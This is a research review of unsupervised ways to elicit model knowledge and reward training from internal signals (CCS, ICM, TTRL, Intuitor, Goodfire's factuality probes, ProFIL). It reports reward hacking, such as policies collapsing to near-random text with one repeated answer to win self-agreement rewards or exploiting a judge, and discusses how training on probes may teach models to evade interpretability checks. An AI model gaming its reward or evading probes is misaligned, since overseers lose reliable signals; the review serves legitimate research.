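The top two rows have the same loss even though they give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate on each test set, which uses a small amount of information from the true labels. They also subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for "No", because otherwise the probe could have learned which word came last.

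Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also added wrongly answered questions before each prompt to test whether CCS still worked when a model's output was misleading. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS holds up better than direct questioning under such prompts comes from a single model.

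### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss becomes

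[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the best possible score. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe has a counterpart with the same loss (in a slightly corrected, symmetrical version) that sorts the questions in any other way one likes.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. To test whether CCS finds them in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then ran CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, 50%. In many runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, CCS identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion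 instead of the review's sentiment. A training reward based on this probe would reward a policy for agreeing with Alice.

Simpler methods that find the main direction of variation in the activations made the same mistakes. They had also done nearly as well as CCS on the original data, which suggests that the consistency loss contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, because a language model also represents other people's beliefs, which can be just as consistent as its own knowledge.

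### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, put a stronger condition on the labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole dataset and looks for labels that a pretrained model can guess from one another. It scores a set of labels D as

U(D) = α·Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

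Here yᵢ is the label on example xᵢ, P is the model's probability for that label given the other labeled examples, and I(D) counts logical contradictions. The weight on predictability, α, usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. If the labels follow the model's idea of harmlessness, the model can predict each label from the other three. If each label gets a probability of 0.9, the logs sum to −0.42, and multiplying by 50 gives −21. If the labels follow no pattern and each gets 0.5, the result is −139. Labels that were all "true" would also be easy to predict, and the penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this.

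Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example, preferably one with a logical connection to an example it has already labelled, such as another answer to the same question.
3. It shows the model all the other labelled examples and takes the label that the model finds likeliest.
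4. If this contradicts an earlier label, it tries the consistent combinations for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the change if U rises. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T falls from 10 towards 0.01.

A drop of 5 in the score therefore has a 61% chance of surviving at the start and almost none at the end. The search can also return to an example and change its label. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels:

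| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

For Alpaca, each human training label came from one crowdworker, while each test label was the majority view of four people. So ICM predicted a group's judgment better than labels from single annotators did. People are bad at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. On that task, ICM reached about 80% accuracy and the human annotators 60%.

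ICM failed completely when Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and its concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun, so its labels were no better than guesses. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this failure. It treats ICM and several related methods as searches for the set of answers that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. Such a search finds the concept most natural to the model, whether or not developers intended it.

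Wen and colleagues also used ICM to produce a reward. They used a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned the model on these labels to get a reward model, then trained an assistant against it for 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant against a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. They evaluated both assistants with another Anthropic reward model, so the comparison could miss faults that reward models tend to share.

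### Harder tests for unsupervised labels

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM's published results with methods that need much less compute in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. One was to show the model its own earlier answers as examples and ask again, and another was to correct contradictory answers before fine-tuning. Combinations of such steps came close to ICM on the same datasets. They conclude that matching the results of training on a few thousand true labels is not very hard on these datasets. With over ten times as many examples, fine-tuning on true labels gained about 10 percentage points, while most of the low-compute methods gained nothing.

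They also found that the TruthfulQA setup leaks information about the true labels. It counts two answers to the same question as consistent only if their assigned labels match when the true labels match and differ when the true labels differ. If one answer is obviously false, this rule can reveal the labels of the others, so part of ICM's 90.9% may come from the true labels.

When other researchers ran Wen and colleagues' code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without true labels would not have known when to stop the search. The search doesn't change the model's weights, so it seems that a coherence score can be over-optimized even when no policy is training on it.

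*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests CCS and several other methods on new, harder datasets, but it does not test any methods that fine-tune the model. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

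Another dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident in the opinions as in the maths. The methods also had trouble recognizing malicious computer commands after training almost entirely on safe ones, and no method without labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models but only 0.67 with the smaller.

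Combining several probes helped in some cases, but nobody seems to have a reliable fix yet for the original problem of prominent distractions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately before running CCS, but Canavan and colleagues found that this step did not meaningfully change their conclusions. They worry most that these methods will fail unnoticed, since people would use them where there are no true labels to reveal a mistake.

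### Confidence and agreement as rewards

CCS and ICM produce a probe or a set of labels. A simpler approach rewards a policy directly for being confident. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses only self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal:

average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The formula does not use the correct answer. Intuitor samples several solutions to a problem and trains the model to make the more self-certain ones more likely. This is score-only training, but the score is computed from the policy's own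 probabilities, so the reader changes with every update.

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) rewards agreement instead. The policy answers a question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The training program then takes 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 otherwise. TTRL trains on a benchmark's questions without using their answers, and repeats the vote as the policy changes.

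*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The sample may happen to favour an answer that isn't the policy's most common one, an error that more samples would correct. The policy's most common answer may also be wrong, and then more samples make the vote more likely to choose it.

These rewards can work well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on three collections of maths problems. For all three, peak accuracy on held-out contests was about double the starting model's. For two of them, that peak matched the accuracy reached by training on the true answers. For DAPO, the hardest collection, it was 75% of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually reached.

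*No Free Lunch* (2025) found that several confidence-based rewards produced similar early gains in base models, which are trained mainly to predict text, but little improvement in models already trained to follow instructions. Part of the early gain may therefore come from learning habits that instruction training already teaches, such as formatting an answer properly.

### From agreement to collapse

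On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. Shafayat and colleagues found that the outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. They point out that this policy is optimal under the reward because identical answers always agree. Stopping early preserves the gains, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known correct answers.

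*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) tested five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each. Nearly all the settings eventually made the policy worse, and even the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 steps. How the policy failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities made answers too short, because every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low entropy, meaning concentrated probabilities, led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Policies trained with self-certainty or majority voting deteriorated most slowly.

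He et al. argue that all such rewards sharpen preferences the model already has. With majority voting, if each round of training reaches the best balance between the reward and a KL penalty of strength β, measured from the previous round's policy, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. Real updates go only part of the way to that balance. If a policy starts by giving a wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 35%, then at β = 1 the wrong answer's share rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, and the correct answer's share falls to 4%. If the more common answer had been correct, the same process would have made the policy more accurate.

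In a test with an entropy reward, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only 3 of 25 cases. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant each problem's leading answer is and how often the vote changes, to try to intervene before the correct answer disappears.

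But training on one problem also affects the answers to others, and this can help even when the votes are wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the initial majority was almost always wrong, and training on them still improved results on two other sets of contest problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests this happens because mistakes specific to single problems tend to cancel out across a large set. In its experiments, held-out problems with a wrong majority answer switched to a correct one about three times as often as they would have through resampling alone. Training on true answers still gave better final results. The paper predicts that majority voting will fail where many problems share the same error, as with widely held misconceptions, which is where a reward for truth would be most valuable.

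Higher confidence after training is weak evidence that a model knows more. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied models that learn repeatedly from their own answers, without a reward. The training mainly changed how concentrated the models' probabilities were and had much less effect on what they knew. Selecting the training data by the model's own confidence made overconfidence worse, though the paper tested this only once.

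### Labels made once and labels made again

A policy that gives the same answer to every problem can earn full reward only because the majority-vote labels change along with it. For example, if 100 problems all have different initial majority answers and developers keep those answers as fixed labels, a policy that always answers "7" earns the reward on at most one problem. The same policy earns full reward on all 100 if the program takes a new vote after every update.

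| Method | What supplies the signal | Does it change as the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | A probe on a frozen model | No |
| ICM | Labels from a search, then a reward model | No |
| TTRL | The policy's latest votes | Yes |
| Intuitor | The policy's latest token probabilities | Yes |

When Shrivastava and colleagues generated new labels between training steps on large datasets, some fine-tuning runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Using a single set of labels made in advance avoided this. But for one of their methods, fixed labels worked significantly worse on small datasets than labels that improved along with the model.

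Recording the labels prevents a policy from earning reward by changing the standard it has to meet, but it doesn't correct mistakes already in the labels. In the 40% and 35% example, the majority answer never changes, so a policy trained on the recorded vote would become just as confidently wrong. A policy trained against a reward model, as Wen and colleagues' assistant was, can still exploit that model's errors.

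### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

He and colleagues found that, with majority voting, runs on 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. They suspect that training on a small set changes the model only narrowly and leaves its general behaviour intact. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a mathematical explanation based on the parameters that problems share.

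Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers, + and −. The policy answers + on problem i with probability p = sigmoid(zᵢ). If three samples vote, the average push on zᵢ is

F(zᵢ) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive when the policy leans towards + and negative when it leans towards −. Each zᵢ is the sum of a part specific to the problem and a shared part with strength λ, such as a general preference for one answer. With learning rate η, training then changes zᵢ at the rate

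(η/N)·F(zᵢ) + η·λ²·(average of F over all problems)

The problem-specific term shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller fraction of the training, but the shared term does not shrink, since every problem contributes to it.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so the average of F is zero. Random sampling then moves every problem slightly towards +. Those that leaned towards + now push harder and those that leaned towards − push less, so the average becomes positive and moves every problem further towards +. This feedback works only while problems are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. If each problem settles on its own answer quickly, the shared drift stops. With many problems, settling takes longer, and the drift has time to overcome their individual leanings.

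In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely at about

N = 2.6 / (λ²·log(0.096/F))

where F is the initial push and 0.096 is its maximum. With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, F is 0.058 and the formula gives about 500 problems. The simulations put the threshold at 536. That this is near He and colleagues' figure of 512 means little, because Ding chose λ and nobody has measured it for their model. The formula does predict that an uncertain model will collapse with fewer problems than a confident one, and that a model whose answers all start outside the undecided range won't collapse at all.

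Ding also trained a small transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version cancelled, by design, any change that moved all the answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. The collapse returned when Ding added a shared parameter back.

The theory was less successful at forecasting. Ding measured each network before training and used the theory to predict whether it would usually collapse, and 71% of these predictions were correct. Most of the wrong predictions underestimated the risk of collapse. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though nearly all its answers were outside the undecided range.

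### Attempts to prevent collapse

Ding's theory suggests adding a bonus for variety across problems, so that the policy loses reward if one answer starts to dominate. In the simulations, a strong enough bonus stopped the collapse and preserved accuracy. In the transformer, the bonus kept the two answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network settled on another pattern that affected many problems at once and had nothing to do with the digits, so a developer who only checked for repeated answers would not have noticed the failure.

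*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Under self-consistency training, the model mostly settled on the same letter for every question, so training on fewer than 128 problems does not always prevent collapse. In some runs, an exploration bonus kept an undecided model from collapsing but was too weak to rescue one that had already collapsed.

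He and colleagues had more success with a task whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Two small Qwen models had to combine given numbers into an expression that reached a target, and were then prompted to judge their own solutions. The reward's accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, but later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The result also depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-trained version succeeded with both.

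## Rewarding factual accuracy with probes on a frozen copy of the model

Rewarding a policy for agreeing with itself cannot correct its most common answer when that answer is wrong. Prasad and colleagues instead based the reward on probes fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's web-based fact-checks of Gemma-3-12B-IT's answers. The trained model's answers contained 58% fewer invented claims than the original model's when the probes also ran during generation, but only 10% fewer when they did not.

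### Fitting the probes

The prompts came from LongFact++, a collection of about 20,000 requests for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemma answered each prompt four times. Gemini then picked out every falsifiable claim and looked each one up twice. If its two verdicts differed, the claim counted as unclear. Of almost 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported, and the rest were unclear.

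Next, Prasad and colleagues showed Gemma the unsupported claims, telling it that a student had written the text and a grader had flagged the claim. Gemma could maintain, retract or correct each claim, and wrote a short continuation to match its choice. It maintained 39% of the claims. A good retraction only has to withdraw the right detail, but a good correction must also supply a true replacement. Gemini judged 69% of Gemma's retractions successful, but only 15% of its corrections.

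The researchers trained four probes on these labels. One finds where each claim begins and ends, another estimates whether the claim is invented, and the other two score retractions and corrections. A claim or a response spans many tokens, so all the probes except the first combine the tokens' activations before making a prediction. With two classes, the formula is

p = sigmoid(w·(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …))

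Here vₜ is computed from token t's activations. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and also depend on the activations, so the probe can learn to give more weight to the tokens that matter, such as a name or a date. The correction probe has five classes, including one for responses that fix the original error but introduce a new one. Its score is the probability it assigns to the class "fixed".

Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes on existing features are harder to exploit than a full reward model, which can fit the same limited data in many ways, some of which generalize badly. Their probes are still far more flexible than a linear probe, so this advantage is a matter of degree.

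### One training step

Each step of reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers. Using its activations, the first two probes flag claims that have at least a 70% estimated chance of being invented.
3. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 responses that maintain, retract or correct it.
4. The frozen copy, now prompted as a judge, checks whether each response is readable, which action it takes and whether it is specific.
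5. The retraction or correction probe scores the response from the frozen copy's activations.
6. The training algorithm updates the policy, comparing each response's reward with the average for its group of 32.

This is score-only training with a frozen reader.

The reward is roughly legibility × relevance × probe score, where legibility and relevance are each 0 or 1, except that an unreadable response gets −0.2. A vague response gets 0. These checks make it harder for the policy to earn a high probe score with strange text. But they also make the reward depend partly on ordinary written judgments by Gemma, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probes would have worked alone.

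Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, so the policy could end up retracting everything. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues set

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probe score − λ)

with the part in brackets kept between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty λ starts at 0, and each step changes it by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4). Suppose a retraction has a probe score of 0.9 and a correction has 0.5. At first the retraction earns 0.585 and the correction 0.5. If 90% of the responses are retractions, λ rises by 0.1 per step, and after three steps the same retraction earns only 0.39.

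Training lasted 360 steps. The KL penalty was weak, with β = 0.02, and after 192 steps Prasad and colleagues started measuring it from the current policy instead of the original model. They tested several saved versions of the policy on new prompts, with Gemini as the grader. Averaged over three random seeds, their counts give:

| Training step | Invented claims per answer | Flagged inventions corrected | Flagged inventions retracted |
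|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 17.5 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 17.3 | 10% | 21% |
| 180 | 16.4 | 12% | 32% |
| 300 | 15.6 | 13% | 43% |
| 360 | 15.8 | 17% | 36% |

By step 60 the policy had learned to retract but corrected almost nothing. The penalty then pushed it towards corrections. The two success rates add up to 53% at step 60 and 52% at step 360, so the later training changed the mix of responses more than the total success rate.

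It also reduced the number of invented claims in ordinary answers from 17.5 to 15.8, as a side effect of practising retractions and corrections. Only the responses to flagged claims earned reward, so the policy had no direct incentive to make its original answers shorter or vaguer.

### Where the 58% comes from

When the trained model is in use, its developers can insert each retraction or correction into the answer right after the flagged claim, and the model continues writing from there. They can also leave the answer unchanged and keep the responses as separate notes. For the best results, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The most common action among them is selected, and the response of that type with the highest probe score is used.

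Prasad and colleagues' appendix gives counts for each setup on 999 test prompts. In the averages below, the number remaining is the number of invented claims in the answer, minus those the model repaired, plus true claims it wrongly retracted or "corrected".

| Setup | Invented claims in the answer | Repaired | True claims wrongly challenged | Remaining | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
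| Trained model alone | 15.8 | – | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model, responses inserted | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, responses kept separate | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, best of 32 responses inserted | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

The fall in the bottom row has three parts. The changed policy accounts for 10 points, reducing invented claims from 17.5 to 15.8. Inserting the responses reduces them further to 9.6, which accounts for another 35 points. Direct repairs, minus the damage to true claims, account for the last 13. Choosing among 32 responses matters little, since a single response per claim still gives a fall of 57%.

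More than half of the 58% reduction in hallucinations is available without any reinforcement learning. The untrained model reached a 31% reduction with the same probes and its own mediocre responses, and 26 of those 31 points came from the effect of inserted responses on the rest of the answer. Training added another 27 points, which is a large improvement, but the 58% figure applies to the model and the monitoring system together.

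Prasad and colleagues suggest that an inserted correction stops the model from building further claims on a false one, and may also make it more careful in general. Answers with insertions contained 59.1 checkable claims on average, against 63.6 for the original model, so a little of the drop in invented claims comes from making fewer claims overall. But the share of claims that were invented, counted before any repairs, also fell from about 28% to 16%.

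Insertions can also disrupt the rest of an answer. One prompt asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model correctly withdrew a detail about a raid on a logging operation, but later wrote that it was not familiar with any such case. It spent the rest of the answer describing the case and then retracting the description. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of failure in about 3% of answers and expect that training on answers with insertions would fix it.

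The trained policy also maintained true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged less than 1% of the time, down from 37% for the original model, because the reward rules give positive rewards only for retractions and corrections. Roughly 85% of the flags are right, so the policy loses only about one true claim per answer. If the probes were less accurate, this behavior would do much more harm.

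### Checks for side effects

Prasad and colleagues found that the trained model had not learned to make fewer claims. Without insertions, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. When Gemini was asked which of two answers was more complete, clear, specific and accurate, it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

The largest change across ten standard benchmarks was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. No other score moved by more than a point. However, some tests ran under conditions that made Gemma look much weaker than it is. The original model scored 23.3 on MATH, where Google reports 83.8, so a loss of mathematical ability might not have shown up.

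The probes also kept working after training. Prasad and colleagues fitted them to the original model's activations, but running a frozen copy of that model alongside the trained one would double the memory needed once the system is in use. They therefore compared how well the reward probes chose among 32 responses using the frozen copy's activations and using the trained model's own. The chosen responses dealt with about 55% of the flagged invented claims in both cases. The detector caught 62% of the invented claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's.

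This is good evidence that a few hundred steps of training with a frozen reader need not make a probe inaccurate. It is weaker evidence that probes withstand optimization pressure, because the reward never depended on the policy's own activations. Only drift in the policy could have made the probes less accurate on those activations, and the policy had not drifted far. Across the factual claims in its answers, the average KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the original model's was less than 0.02 per token. The divergence was about a quarter larger on invented claims than on supported ones, though it varied a lot between answers.

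Goodfire draws the stronger conclusion that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". But Prasad and colleagues did not train a comparison policy rewarded by probes on its own activations, so we can't tell from their results how much the frozen copy contributed.

The reward probes were somewhat less useful for choosing between responses after training. Using them to pick the best of 32 responses raised the share of flagged fabrications that the original model dealt with from 17% to 31%, but raised the trained model's share only from 52% to 55%. This may be because the trained model's responses already scored well on the probes, leaving less room for the same probes to pick out better ones.

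### Could Gemma have graded itself?

Prasad and colleagues compared using probes to choose among Gemma's responses with a seemingly simpler method, having Gemma rate its own responses from 1 to 10. With 256 responses from the original model for each flagged claim, choosing by probe dealt with 34% of the inventions and choosing by rating dealt with 22%. When choosing by rating, going from 2 responses to 256 hardly increased the share of inventions replaced with a true claim.

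In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a policy on Gemma's ratings, and it made up more information than before. The run was too expensive to repeat with the final method, so the result is only suggestive. Early on, they also tried fine-tuning Gemma directly on the data used to train the correction probe, but this raised the rate of successful corrections by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

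Goodfire offers some guesses about why a model might not use the information in its activations. A model that also writes fiction may not reliably detect that the task calls for facts. The network may also check a fact at an earlier layer than the one that produces the claim, and the two layers may be poorly connected.

### What the labels cost and what they miss

In the paper's cost comparison, Gemini costs $344,000 (32,768 responses per step × 300 steps × $35 per thousand searches) and the probes cost $3,800 (12.43 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 per GPU-hour). Neither figure includes the labels used to fit the probes. Checking 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, takes about a million requests, and grading the retractions and corrections takes some 660,000 more. At the same price and one search per request, these labels would cost nearly $60,000. Including them makes the probes about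 six times cheaper than Gemini for a single run, rather than ninety times, though developers can reuse the probes.

The more serious limit is that Gemini supplied the labels and then graded the trained model, using the same prompts and search tools for both. If the policy learned a systematic error from Gemini's labels, that error would count as an improvement in the final test. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand but give no error rate.

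The randomly chosen examples show what kinds of correction Gemini accepts. One answer cited a motor vehicle collision "on I-95 at Exit 27" as a cause of severe blood loss. The policy's correction said that the condition usually comes from internal bleeding or dehydration, not a particular accident, and Gemini marked this as fixed. In another example, the policy replaced an invented 2010 study with a remark that numerous studies support the general point. Both corrections are true and more useful than the original claims, but they replace a specific claim with a general one, which is easier than finding the right fact. The reward includes a stricter check that caps unspecific corrections at 0.65, the same limit as for retractions.

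The probes also make mistakes. In the scored examples that Prasad and colleagues print, one failed correction received 0.785, while a successful one received 0.941. The policy did not visibly exploit such errors within 360 steps, but Prasad and colleagues accept that this could change with further training.

All test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, with an added instruction to give many specific facts. It is unknown whether the trained model invents less in ordinary conversation.

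An internal feature that correlates with success does not always work as a reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* studied a robot controller in which sparse autoencoder features tracked the stage of a task and, in a small pilot, its outcome. Using these features to choose actions raised the internal reward far above that of random choices, but the robot did not succeed more often. Goodfire's reward probes had the advantage that their labels measured what the policy was learning to do.

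### Intentional design and its critics

Goodfire calls the experiment its first demonstration of "intentional design", a plan to control what a model learns from each training example. In a Goodfire essay, its chief scientist Tom McGrath gives the example of a model that trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang, and gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. To see both effects in one update, Goodfire computes the dot product of each sparse autoencoder feature's direction with the gradient, weighted by how active the feature is. A large value marks a concept that the example would change. Developers could then let the model learn the mathematics without the slang.

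Deleting the slang directions from the gradient would break Goodfire's rule of not fighting backprop, but the essay says better algorithms exist and lists gradient routing among its inspirations. The factuality experiment follows the rule more simply. No gradient flows through the probe, and writing a better response was apparently easier than writing one that fooled the probe. But the experiment didn't involve selecting parts of an update, so its success is little evidence about whether the more ambitious plan would work.

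*goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post published soon after the essay, criticised intentional design as an instance of the Most Forbidden Technique, though its author was unsure whether choosing among parts of a gradient avoids the problem. One reply argued that it does only if developers can interpret every part correctly, because the training pressure otherwise moves into the parts they don't understand. This objection applies more strongly to the plan for selecting updates than to the factuality work, where developers can use web searches to check the model's final behaviour regardless of what has happened inside it.

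Some critics worry less about the experiments than about who might use them. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one objected to Goodfire helping leading AI companies train on internals, because those companies may need to keep the same tools out of training in order to test whether a model is safe. Another predicted that a company with a useful technique would assume it was harmless until someone proved that it hid misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda, who wrote the essay, doubted that selling to such companies was Goodfire's main plan. He added that interpretability includes many tools, and training that breaks one may leave others intact.

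McGrath proposes a similar defence: using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute because they run at every step, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. He concedes that both sets rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so they may fail together. Prasad and colleagues did not try this separation in the factuality experiment, since after training they checked the same probes they had used during it.

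In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, which makes the critics' worry more concrete.

Goodfire's founders discussed the method in March on *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to a summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), they would for now avoid using rewards from internal states to make models less deceptive and would concentrate on measurable problems such as invented facts. In the August episode, *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam rejected a blanket ban on training with internals but called the evidence mixed, because models evade the probe in some cases and not in others. He suggested that probes might survive training on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected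 answers but not long runs of reinforcement learning with a verifier, which now make up a large part of how companies train their strongest models.

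## Filtering out padded reasoning, and the choice between frozen and changing readers

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and they often keep going after they have settled on the answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) call these extra steps "reasoning theater" and train models to leave them out. Their method, ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning), uses the kind of probe that Prasad and colleagues used for factual accuracy, again on a frozen copy of the starting model. But ProFIL uses the probe to select which rollouts may earn a reward, not to supply the reward itself.

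### Labels from forced answers

To find where padding begins, Parekh and Goyal cut a reasoning chain after each step, tell the model to stop and answer, and check the result. The first cut that gives the correct answer is the commitment point, and every later step counts as padding. If a ten-step chain first yields the correct answer at step 4, steps 5 to 10 are padding. For programming problems, a script runs the code the model writes at each cut and accepts it if it passes more than half of the tests. Nobody has to read the reasoning, but every problem needs a known answer or a test suite.

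This definition doesn't count self-correction as padding. In one maths problem, the task is to find how far outside a dragon's reach a character can stand and still hit it with a javelin. If the model is stopped after its first step, it answers 1,200 feet, the javelin's range. In the next step it subtracts the dragon's reach and gets the correct answer, 200 feet, so only the restatement after that step is padding.

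The labels record whether the answer was already available and don't measure whether the reasoning was sound. A chain that never reaches the correct answer has no padding by definition, even if it repeats itself.

### How the filter changes an update

Parekh and Goyal fitted one probe per task to the base model's activations at two layers, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on held-out examples. During training, the policy writes eight rollouts per problem. The frozen copy processes each one, the probe estimates the probability that each step is padding, and the average over the steps is p̄. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a rollout with p̄ below a threshold τ gets

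r̃ = r, and advantage A = (r̃ − mean of r̃) / (standard deviation of r̃)

A rollout at or above the threshold gets r̃ = 0 and A = 0. The mean and standard deviation still cover all eight rollouts.

Suppose four of the eight answers are correct, and the probe flags two of them as padded and no others. Ordinary training would give each correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. With the filter, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two concise correct answers get 1.7, the wrong ones get −0.6 and the padded ones get 0. The update makes concise correct answers more likely without directly making padded ones less likely. A wrong answer that the probe flags also gets 0, so it isn't penalized. If the probe flagged all four correct answers, the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

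### What ProFIL achieved

Parekh and Goyal trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on four tasks, with and without the filter. The padding rate below is the share of answers that the probe scores at 0.9 or higher. For ToolUse, it is the average share of planning blocks within an answer that score that high. Accuracy is based on the final model's most likely output.

| Task | Test items | Padding rate, ordinary → ProFIL | Reported fall | Accuracy, ordinary → ProFIL |
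|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 500 | 0.006 → 0.000 | about 100% | 0.778 → 0.830 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 131 | 0.267 → 0.076 | 72% | 0.214 → 0.183 |
| ToolUse (multi-step tool calls) | 68 | 0.527 → 0.468 | 11% | 0.529 → 0.559 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 500 | 0.016 → 0.008 | 50% | 0.624 → 0.624 |

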